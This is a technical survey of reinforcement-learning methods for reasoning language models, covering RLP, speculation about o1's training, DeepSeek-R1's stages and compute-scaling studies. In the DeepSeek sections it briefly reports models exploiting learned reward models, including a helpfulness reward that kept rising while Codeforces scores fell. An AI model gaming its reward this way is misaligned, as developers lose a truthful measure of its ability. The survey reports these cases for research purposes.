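On the hardest tokens, the trained model's accuracy reached 23.75%, compared with 20.43% for the starting model when it predicted directly. When the starting model reasoned first, it got only 1.41% right, so the training must have partly taught it to do an unfamiliar task. The text consisted of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, so it was not ordinary text.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, stayed closer to Quiet-STaR. Their reward for a thought c before the token x is

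r(c) = log p(x | text so far, c) − log p̄(x | text so far),

where p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. Averaged over the tokens that could come next, this equals the amount by which the thought reduces the ordinary pretraining loss. The method then subtracts the average reward of the thoughts sampled at that position. Since p̄ gives the same value for all of them, it cancels out, leaving each thought's log-probability compared with the group average, as in Quiet-STaR. The practical differences lie elsewhere. RLP keeps the negative values, clips its updates and allows thoughts of 2,048 tokens.

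The limit on thought length strongly affected performance. With thoughts limited to 64 tokens, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 11.5% on mathematics and science benchmarks, far below its score before training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 42.2%, and doubling that limit added almost nothing. The benchmarks require written solutions, so the 64-token model had probably learned to stop too early.

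RLP also outscored Dong and colleagues' method, 42.9% to 35.7%, with equal computation. Hatamizadeh and colleagues credit their graded reward, which can differ between thoughts even when none leads to the right token. Dong and colleagues had found that partial credit for wrong tokens made little difference, but their partial credit took a different form and their starting model could already reason, so both findings may hold.

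In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a model to predict the next sentence. Another model judged whether the prediction meant the same as the real sentence. They also trained the first model to fill in missing sentences, and added curated mathematics questions to the web text.

All three groups then applied reinforcement learning with checked answers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned on worked solutions before this step. The table gives accuracy with and without the earlier training on text.

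| Model and test | Before, without | Before, with | After, without | After, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 14B, checkable questions | 51.2% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 58.3% |
| Li and colleagues, 4B, AIME 2024 | 20.6% | 27.2% | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1.7B, average | 30.3% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 12B, average | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

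Hatamizadeh and colleagues' final scores are higher, and they write that the gains "compound" with later training, but their lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 on their larger model. Li and colleagues' lead shrank from 6.6 to 2.3. Training on checked answers would apparently have taught the models much of what they learned from text. Dong and colleagues' lead did not shrink, but their second stage used only 256 problems and barely improved either model.

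*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) combines these ideas with imitation. A much larger reasoning model inserted thoughts into ordinary documents, and Llama-3-8B learned to imitate the result. Llama-3-8B was then trained to write its own thoughts, with the larger model judging whether they led to the right continuation. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it averaged 38% on five benchmarks, compared with 12% for the base model given only that final stage. The imitation stage alone brought significant gains, so some of the improvement came from the larger model's reasoning.

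*REER-PT* (2026) doesn't use reinforcement learning. It writes thoughts in advance, keeps those that make the following text easier to predict, and trains on them in the ordinary way, for gains of up to 2.07 points on several benchmarks. STaR filters thoughts in a similar way, but keeps those that lead to correct answers. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) argues against learning to reason by predicting ordinary text, on the grounds that next-token prediction is only a proxy for reasoning well, and trains on data from reasoning tasks instead.

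### Was Quiet-STaR behind Strawberry?

Before o1 came out, journalists knew it by the code name Strawberry, and earlier as Q*. In July 2024, Reuters quoted an unnamed source who saw similarities between Strawberry and STaR (*OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, 2024). The comparison calls for caution because, according to the same report, how Strawberry worked was a closely kept secret even inside OpenAI, and the internal document Reuters saw described its purpose but not how it worked. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, spoke to Reuters about STaR's potential but had no knowledge of the project.

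Others extended the comparison to Quiet-STaR. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's Strawberry project reportedly cracks over 90% of tough math contest problems* (2024), pointed out that "Quiet-STaR" could be shortened to "Q*". But rumours about Q* had begun in autumn 2023, months before the Quiet-STaR paper appeared. Code names are poor evidence in any case. Simon Willison's blog quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying the team picked "Strawberry" as a random word.

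The reported details fit STaR better than Quiet-STaR. Reuters' source described a special kind of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, while Quiet-STaR continues pretraining on web text. The Information, in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business*, reported that OpenAI had trained Strawberry on programming problems, whose solutions a computer can check. But we can infer little about OpenAI's training method from a resemblance to STaR, because nearly every method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning resembles STaR.

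Quiet-STaR is therefore better seen as a separate branch than as an ancestor of o1. OpenAI could have used something similar earlier in training, but no public evidence suggests that it did. There is clearer evidence that reasoning models influenced later work on learning to think while predicting text. Dong and colleagues started from a model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Tan and colleagues took their thoughts and judgements from an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

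## What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 revealed about their training

Most of what outsiders know about o1's training comes from a launch post, some talks and interviews, and one later paper. DeepSeek published far more about R1, including its training settings and two approaches that failed. Its paper described in detail how to train a model about as strong as o1, though OpenAI may have trained o1 differently.

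### What OpenAI disclosed

In its launch post of September 2024, OpenAI said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, in a "highly data-efficient" process. One graph showed o1's AIME accuracy rising with the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and another showed it rising with the computation spent on answering. Both plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required several times as much of it.

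According to the post, o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. In a talk OpenAI hosted that October, its researcher Giambattista Parascandolo said imitation was not enough because people rarely write down their inner monologue, so there is little of it to learn from. He said reinforcement learning let the model develop its own way of reasoning.

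Hunter Lightman, who had led OpenAI's work on step labels, said in the Sequoia Capital interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that the new method outscored all the specialised systems his team had built for mathematics. He had doubted that a model that predicts one token at a time would ever backtrack, until he read chains of thought in which the model wrote that something was wrong and stepped back.

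OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from users and showed a summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the model's unaltered thoughts. It said it could not train user preferences or policy compliance into the chain of thought if that monitoring was to work. This is a rare statement about what the training left out, but it leaves open whether OpenAI graded the reasoning steps for correctness.

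OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that o1 had learned to write and run code, so it could test a program and revise it within a single attempt. To enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, OpenAI continued training o1 with reinforcement learning, concentrating on hard programming problems. The resulting model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and OpenAI built a selection system that grouped programs with identical outputs and ranked the groups using tests and a learned scoring function.

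| System | Rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 |
| o1-preview, the early version released first | 1258 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with further training on programming | 1807 |
| The same model with the selection system | 2214 |
| o3, an early version | 2724 |

OpenAI trained o3, o1's successor, with much more computation and no hand-built strategy for contests. o3 learned on its own to check some of its solutions. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slower but simpler, and compared the two outputs. On the IOI problems, o3 scored 396 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, while the o1 system had scored 213. OpenAI still selected which programs to submit, sampling 1,024 per problem and choosing the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

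None of these accounts specifies the algorithm, the reward, the set of problems, the number of attempts at each, or whether people wrote example chains of thought before reinforcement learning began. The term "reinforcement learning" can refer to several methods. Google DeepMind used the term for AlphaProof, which learns only from successful attempts, and STaR's filtering is close to a policy gradient.

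### Four guesses about o1

By the end of 2024, outsiders had settled on four main explanations of how o1 was trained. The Alignment Forum post *o1 a technical primer* sorts them by how a verifier uses the model's attempts, following a talk by Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter.

One guess is that the verifier filters the model's attempts so that the model imitates only its successes, an approach researchers had been publishing on for years. The post objects that filtering seems too inefficient and can only loosely be called reinforcement learning.

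Rush thought it more likely that OpenAI used process rewards, with a verifier scoring partial solutions. If one model both wrote and judged the reasoning in the same stretch of text, that could explain why o1 seems to stop and assess its own work. But there was no public example of a model trained that way.

The third guess is that the verifier guides a search during training, and the model learns to reproduce what the search found. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, favours this approach because search finds better solutions than plain sampling, which makes better training data. Expert iteration rests on the same argument. Search might also explain o1's backtracking, but it takes a lot of computation and had rarely succeeded in open research on language models.

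The last guess was that OpenAI constructed examples of self-correction. In a version the writer Gwern suggested, a program takes a wrong chain of thought, inserts "wait, that's wrong" at a random point, and adds further attempts until one is right. Ordinary fine-tuning on such texts would teach a model to recover from mistakes. The post describes this as unlikely because OpenAI's staff had called self-correction emergent. Noam Brown said the team was still discussing how to enable such behaviour when the model developed it on its own.

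A commenter on the post warned against relying on single sentences from a marketing announcement. Another replied that OpenAI's sample chains of thought supported the claim, since o1 keeps writing "Alternatively" while working on a cipher and "Wait" while working on a chemistry problem. The samples are good evidence that o1 changed course while reasoning, but they don't show how it learned to do so.

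One commenter thought the setup could be much simpler: the model adds text to what it has written so far, and when it stops, a check such as a unit test gives it a reward. Someone replied that OpenAI had never committed itself to the straightforward interpretation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero essentially as the commenter described.

### Lambert's change of mind about search

Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the research institute Ai2, at first believed OpenAI's hints about search. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published in his newsletter Interconnects soon after the launch, he guessed that OpenAI had rewarded individual steps in training and that the released model searched while answering, with a verifier judging each step. That December he argued the opposite in another post, *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*.

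The graph of accuracy against computation per answer had been an important reason to suspect that o1 used search, because it seemed to show that OpenAI could choose how much computation to spend, as it could by widening a search. Lambert pointed out that ordinary sampling could produce the same graph. OpenAI could have had o1 answer each question many times, grouped the answers by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. He also doubted that a model could reliably produce one step of reasoning at a time in ordinary language, as a branching search requires.

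Lambert's own team had trained Tülu 3 with rewards that depended only on the outcome. When they let this training run much longer than was useful, the model began to write "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought. Lambert gives no counts, so this is an anecdote, but it suggests that checking can appear without a tree search or rewards for individual steps. According to Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025), the Tülu 3 paper was the first to propose reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards under that name, so the name is newer than o1, although the practice is older.

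Lambert still suspected that OpenAI did more than check o1's answers. He thought that when o1 reached a wrong answer, OpenAI had another language model find where the reasoning failed and write a next step for o1 to continue from. This would retain elements of both process rewards and constructed corrections. He also thought OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples.

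### R1-Zero: checked answers and little else

DeepSeek described two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Nature published in revised form later that year as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The simpler one, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek did not fine-tune it on worked solutions first. In the prompt, DeepSeek told the model only to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

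Each training step had three parts.

1. Sample 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, at a temperature of 1.
2. Score each attempt by adding an accuracy reward, from an answer key or a set of tests, to a format reward for using the markers.
3. Compare the 16 scores for each question and update the model with GRPO.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, so R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million attempts. For efficiency, DeepSeek generated enough attempts for 16 steps at a time, so it drew new samples from the latest model about 650 times. The expert-iteration runs of 2020 to 2025 did so two to eight times. The KL penalty was tiny, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1-Zero close to its starting point.

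The questions had to have answers that were easy to check. DeepSeek's reasoning set had 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, and it excluded mathematical proofs. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome and process reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or 86.7% with a majority vote, and its answers grew steadily longer. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Slides from Stanford's 2026 reinforcement learning course, CS224R, describe R1-Zero as "GRPO scaled up".

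R1-Zero also began to revise its work. In one example, it squared both sides of an equation, expanded the result, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Longer answers may explain part of that rise. The count for "wait" is stronger evidence, because R1-Zero hardly used the word early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000.

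DeepSeek presents this behaviour as a product of reinforcement learning, although a base model may already contain the beginnings of it. V3-Base's training data also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add deliberately. To rule out an effect from reasoning models, DeepSeek ran about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. R1-Zero's gains therefore probably did not depend on text copied from o1, although the Qwen model scored far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

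Long chains of thought also seem to work better than many short attempts. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the finished R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a majority vote over 16 of its answers barely helped, though it used more tokens in total than R1. DeepSeek points out that independent attempts can't build on one another. However, R1 and GPT-4o have different underlying models, so length is only part of the explanation.

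### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English in a single chain of thought. The model also did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems.

1. **Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these.
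2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This followed R1-Zero's method, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language.
3. **Rejection sampling.** The stage-2 model wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
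4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Checked answers again supplied the reward for reasoning, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

Stage 3 is the familiar loop of sampling, filtering and imitation. DeepSeek reports that this fine-tuning started again from V3-Base, although the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes it as continuing from the stage-2 model. STaR and ReST-EM had also returned to the base model. Stage 1 also uses rejection sampling, with R1-Zero as the source, so both rounds of fine-tuning relied on solutions from models trained with reinforcement learning.

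The last column in this table is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

After all four stages, R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on a Chinese olympiad, with 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%. The pipeline mostly improved programming and everyday usefulness. Imitation still worked very well once good examples existed. Training V3-Base on a few thousand of them raised its AIME score from about 16% to 59%. In stage 3, a fresh copy of the base model scored four points higher on AIME than the model whose answers it had imitated, though AIME is a small test and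 the copy scored slightly lower on the larger MATH-500.

For the first stage of R1's training, DeepSeek chose examples that included reflection and verification, and had them written in the first person. DeepSeek says the vivid style of R1's reasoning mainly reflects this engineering. R1 therefore had some help of the kind Gwern guessed, so only R1-Zero is good evidence that self-correction can increase without such examples.

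Two of DeepSeek's settings relate to earlier problems with policy-gradient training. In stage 2, it set the clipping limit ε to 10, compared with the common 0.2, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold on one batch before clipping took effect. DeepSeek found that a low limit cut off the learning signal from many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable. Xiong and colleagues had seen a benefit from a far smaller increase in the limit. In stage 4, DeepSeek used the learned reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In an experiment with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

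### Why DeepSeek gave up step grading and tree search

DeepSeek gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers. OpenAI had used a learned scoring function to rank o1's answers, which raised its AIME score from 74% with one sample to 93% with a thousand.

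DeepSeek also tried tree search. It had the model divide its answers into marked parts and searched over them, guided by a value model, as AlphaZero had done in board games. It then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, so DeepSeek limited how far each point in the tree could branch, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also could not train the value model, which guided every step of the search, well enough for each round to improve on the last.

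AlphaProof succeeded with a similar design, but part of its task was easier because Lean defines each step and shows what remains to be proved. In ordinary language, the value model has to score an argument that the model writing it may later abandon.

DeepSeek argues for GRPO over PPO on the same grounds. PPO's value network must predict the final reward from an unfinished chain of thought, and the prediction becomes less reliable when the model often reverses itself. In a test on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO at its usual setting, which relies partly on the value network's intermediate predictions, did much worse than GRPO. PPO nearly caught up when DeepSeek changed the setting so that each advantage depended on the final reward. DeepSeek also suspects that PPO's KL penalty discourages long answers, because the penalty adds up over every token.

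DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove that these methods can't produce a reasoning model. The failures count against two of the four guesses about o1 only in that one capable group found both methods impractical and did well without them.

### Small models learn by copying

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, with no reinforcement learning. It trained another model, the same size as one of these, with reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps.

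| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen, 1.5B, copying R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen, 32B, copying R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |

Training a 32B model on R1's outputs beat training it with reinforcement learning by more than 25 points on AIME and took far less compute. The model could learn long reasoning from R1's examples rather than develop it by trial and error. DeepSeek says that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement-learning runs.

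This result makes a model's behaviour weaker evidence of how it was trained. A model whose long chains of thought include expressions of doubt and backtracking may have learned this through reinforcement learning, or it may have learned to imitate filtered text from another model trained that way. Plain fine-tuning, the method behind STaR, is enough for such imitation.

### From R1 back to o1

R1-Zero shows that a strong base model, questions with checkable answers, a reward for right answers and a standard policy-gradient algorithm are enough to reach roughly o1's level in mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, and the December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2%. On AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek trained the model, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. But OpenAI may have used a different method. It could have graded steps or run searches and reached the same level at greater expense,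 or started with the simple method and added parts that DeepSeek didn't need.

Before R1, people proposed that o1 used search and process rewards partly because answer checking seemed too crude to produce backtracking. R1 showed that it can, so anyone who claims that OpenAI used a more elaborate method now needs evidence other than backtracking. Tülu 3 also supports the simpler explanation. OpenAI cites R1 and Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as independent work showing that learned chains of thought improve performance in mathematics and programming, but the citation doesn't confirm that these models share o1's training method.

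OpenAI disclosed a little more about its training after R1. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes o3's problem-solving strategies to "end-to-end RL" and describes programming problems as objectively gradable. Both statements are consistent with a recipe like R1-Zero's, but the first is about o3, and the second does not specify the reward. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei was asked how a later model had been trained for mathematical proofs and answered that reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour and penalises bad. Taken literally, that would mean negative weights for failures, but it is a general definition. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says the team applied reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to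 verify, so by 2025 OpenAI had methods that went beyond answer keys, though it is unclear whether any of them date back to o1.

In the table below, "unknown" means that OpenAI's statements about o1 leave the matter open.

| Component | Early precedent | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable reward | Proof checking in GPT-f (2020), answer keys in STaR (2022) | Yes, for all reasoning tasks | Unknown, but likely |
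| Repeated sampling | Cobbe and colleagues (2021), 100 solutions per problem | 16 attempts per question | Unknown |
| Imitation of successes | Expert iteration (2017), STaR (2022) | Stages 1 and 3, but not R1-Zero | Unknown |
| Negative weights for failures | REINFORCE with a baseline (1992) | Yes, through GRPO | Unknown |
| Continual updates | REINFORCE (1992), in mathematics by 2023 with Math-Shepherd | About 650 fresh batches in R1-Zero | Unknown |
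| Step grading | Uesato and colleagues (2022) | Tried and abandoned | Unknown |
| Search during training | Expert iteration (2017), GPT-f (2020) | Tried and abandoned | Unknown |
| Long outputs | None comparable; Quiet-STaR's thoughts had about 16 tokens | Up to 65,536 tokens in R1-Zero | Yes |
| Scale | AlphaZero (2017) in games, AlphaProof (2024) in formal proof | 10,400 updates in R1-Zero | Large, amount unknown |

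Every part of R1's training algorithm has a precedent from before o1. The only item in the table without one is the length of the outputs, which DeepSeek permitted but did not directly reward. R1-Zero received the same reward for a correct answer whether it took 500 tokens or 50,000, so its chains of thought grew because longer ones more often ended in the right answer, and perhaps partly because of how GRPO treats long wrong answers.

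## What compute, the base model and training each contribute

The training loops of 2022 to 2024 levelled off quickly. Havrilla and colleagues stopped expert iteration after two rounds, Singh and colleagues gained less than a point on MATH from a third round, and STaR still failed nine in ten grade-school test problems after dozens of rounds. But R1-Zero kept improving for thousands of updates. It had far more computing power than most earlier runs, a much better base model, and a training method that drew fresh samples hundreds of times. All three changed at once, so most of the evidence on what each contributed comes from later experiments.

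### How much larger the later runs were

Many early runs used very little compute. Yuan and colleagues used 10 GPU-hours to sample solutions from LLaMA-7B. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours on H800 chips. The number of attempts grew much less, from about 750,000 to 5.3 million. Most of the extra compute went into using a larger model and generating longer attempts, which could run to tens of thousands of tokens, compared with a few lines for a grade-school solution.

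The 2022 expert-iteration run by Polu and colleagues is an exception. It used about 48,000 A100-hours, nearly half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero. R1-Zero ran on H800s, which do roughly three times as much arithmetic per hour as A100s, so it used perhaps six or seven times as much computation. The large compute budget of the 2022 run did little for its weak 774-million-parameter model, whose miniF2F score rose by only three points.

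Estimates of the compute used for R1's reinforcement learning differ widely. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts it at about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or 20% of pretraining compute, with about 2 trillion tokens generated. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's at 3.75% of pretraining compute. DeepSeek's published settings are more consistent with the lower figure. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, R1-Zero would have generated only about 210 billion tokens, and R1's later stages are unlikely to have generated the remaining 1.8 trillion or so in Epoch AI's estimate.

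By October 2026, spending had grown well beyond this. *MiMo-V2.6*, a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model at \$2.6 million. At \$2 per GPU-hour, the cloud price Epoch AI uses, that would buy 1.3 million GPU-hours.

| Run | Computation |
|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023), 7B model | 10 GPU-hours for sampling |
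| Expert iteration in Lean (2022), 0.8B model | 48,000 A100-hours |
| R1-Zero (2025), 37B active parameters | 100,000 H800-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025), 253B model | 140,000 H100-hours |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | \$2.6 million |

A good reasoning model doesn't always need a large reinforcement learning run of its own. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took only 90 steps, with eight attempts at each of 64 problems per step. Epoch AI estimates that this used less than 0.01% of the computation used for pretraining. But the model had first learned to imitate solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, so it relied heavily on training that OpenAI had already done.

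OpenAI has not published o1's budget. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) said it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute and still saw clear gains. An OpenAI chart shows o3 using ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI argues that the chart must count only reinforcement learning compute, because it also includes an early version of o1 that used about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored about 25% on AIME. A model could hardly have scored that high if the figure included pretraining.

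Comparing o1 with o3 would be a fairly clean test of reinforcement learning if both started from the same base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. This is an analyst firm's claim, not OpenAI's. Even if it is right, OpenAI changed more than the amount of compute. It also trained o3 to use tools and may have improved the training problems and graders.

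### How performance rises with reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues asked whether the early part of a training run predicts the rest. They fitted the pass rate R, after an amount of computation C, to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 60% and B is 1. The model reaches 45% at C_mid, 52.5% at three times C_mid and 57% at nine times C_mid. If B is 2, it reaches 57% at three times C_mid.

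The main run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the model's performance in the first half of the run closely predicted its performance in the second. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the prediction applies to familiar kinds of mathematics.

In the study, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, some design choices changed the model's performance ceiling, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it.

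| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | |
| A loss that caps the probability ratio without cutting off a token's update | much higher than with ordinary clipping | |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher | slower at first |
| Larger batches | higher | slower at first |
| A larger model | much higher | passed the 8B model with a sixth of the computation |
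| Sending each updated model to the samplers at once | about the same | much faster |
| Dividing advantages by the standard deviation | about the same | about the same |
| 8 to 32 attempts per problem, with the batch size fixed | about the same | about the same |

Numerical precision matters because one program generates the attempts and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. PPO's ratio compares these probabilities, so small numerical errors distort every update. Some of the choices also overlap in their effects. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in their finished recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling.

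They also found that methods that do best with little compute can do worse than others with a lot. Short comparisons like those of 2023 and early 2024 could therefore have favoured a method with a low performance ceiling. Nobody has fitted such curves to STaR or ReST-EM, but if those methods were already close to their ceilings, more compute would have added little.

The newest tests gave less consistent results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, then continued to step 350. They compared the S-shaped curve with a line that has no ceiling, in which scores rise steadily with the logarithm of computation. When the model trained on mathematics alone, its scores followed the straight line more closely. When it trained on mathematics and programming, its scores flattened and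 the straight line overestimated them. Predictions worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. The two curves are nearly the same over a short range, so a run that still looks straight may just be far from its ceiling.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the approach to choosing the model size and training settings. It tests its predictions at ten times the computation used to fit them, then uses them to set up a run at a hundred times that computation. In the largest runs, part of the budget now goes to grading answers. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), generating attempts took 43.8% of the budget, updating the model 43.5% and grading 12.7%.

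Improving a model through reinforcement learning may also require very large increases in training compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He concludes that the rapid gains depended on a very low starting point and that further increases of this size will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

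### A better model to start from

Yuan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a better base model mattered more than their own method. They compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and found that accuracy on GSM8K rose roughly linearly as the loss fell. With eight worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B scored 11.0% at a loss of 1.8, and LLaMA-33B scored 35.6% at a loss of 1.62. Fine-tuning on human solutions added about 25 points to the 7B model's score and 19 to the 33B model's. The comparison is rough because losses aren't strictly comparable between models trained on different text. DeepSeek-V4's larger base model scores 92.6% on GSM8K, far above anything the methods of 2023 achieved with LLaMA. Some of that difference may come from similar problems in the newer model's pretraining data rather than from better general ability.

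The base model also affects how quickly a model improves during reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in chess, where they could control all of the pretraining data. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final performance well. The reward also rose faster in models that had seen more pretraining tokens, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If the same is true of language, a weak base model starts lower and also gains less from each hour of reinforcement learning.

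A model's habits may matter as much as its overall quality. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues gave two 3-billion-parameter models the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work and back out of failed attempts, while Llama rarely did either. When they first fine-tuned Llama on examples that showed these habits, the same reinforcement learning brought it level with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well if they showed the habits, and so did further pretraining on mathematical text selected for the same habits. Countdown rewards trying many combinations, so checking and backtracking may matter less on other tasks.

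The 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 21 points on MATH problems when its rewards were random, compared with about 29 when they were correct. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or nothing from random rewards. The paper traced the effect to PPO-style clipping, which can favour what a model already does often, even when the rewards carry no information about which attempts are right. Qwen often reasoned by writing code, though it couldn't run it, and its answers were more often correct when it did so. Training made this habit more common.

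Memorization probably explains part of this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often complete a MATH test question word for word from its first 60%, so it had probably seen the questions in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Other critics pointed out that these studies sometimes scored the untrained model too low, for example because it didn't put its answer in the expected format. The results with random rewards are therefore weak evidence about learning to reason, but they are a good reason to distrust any method tested only on Qwen and MATH.

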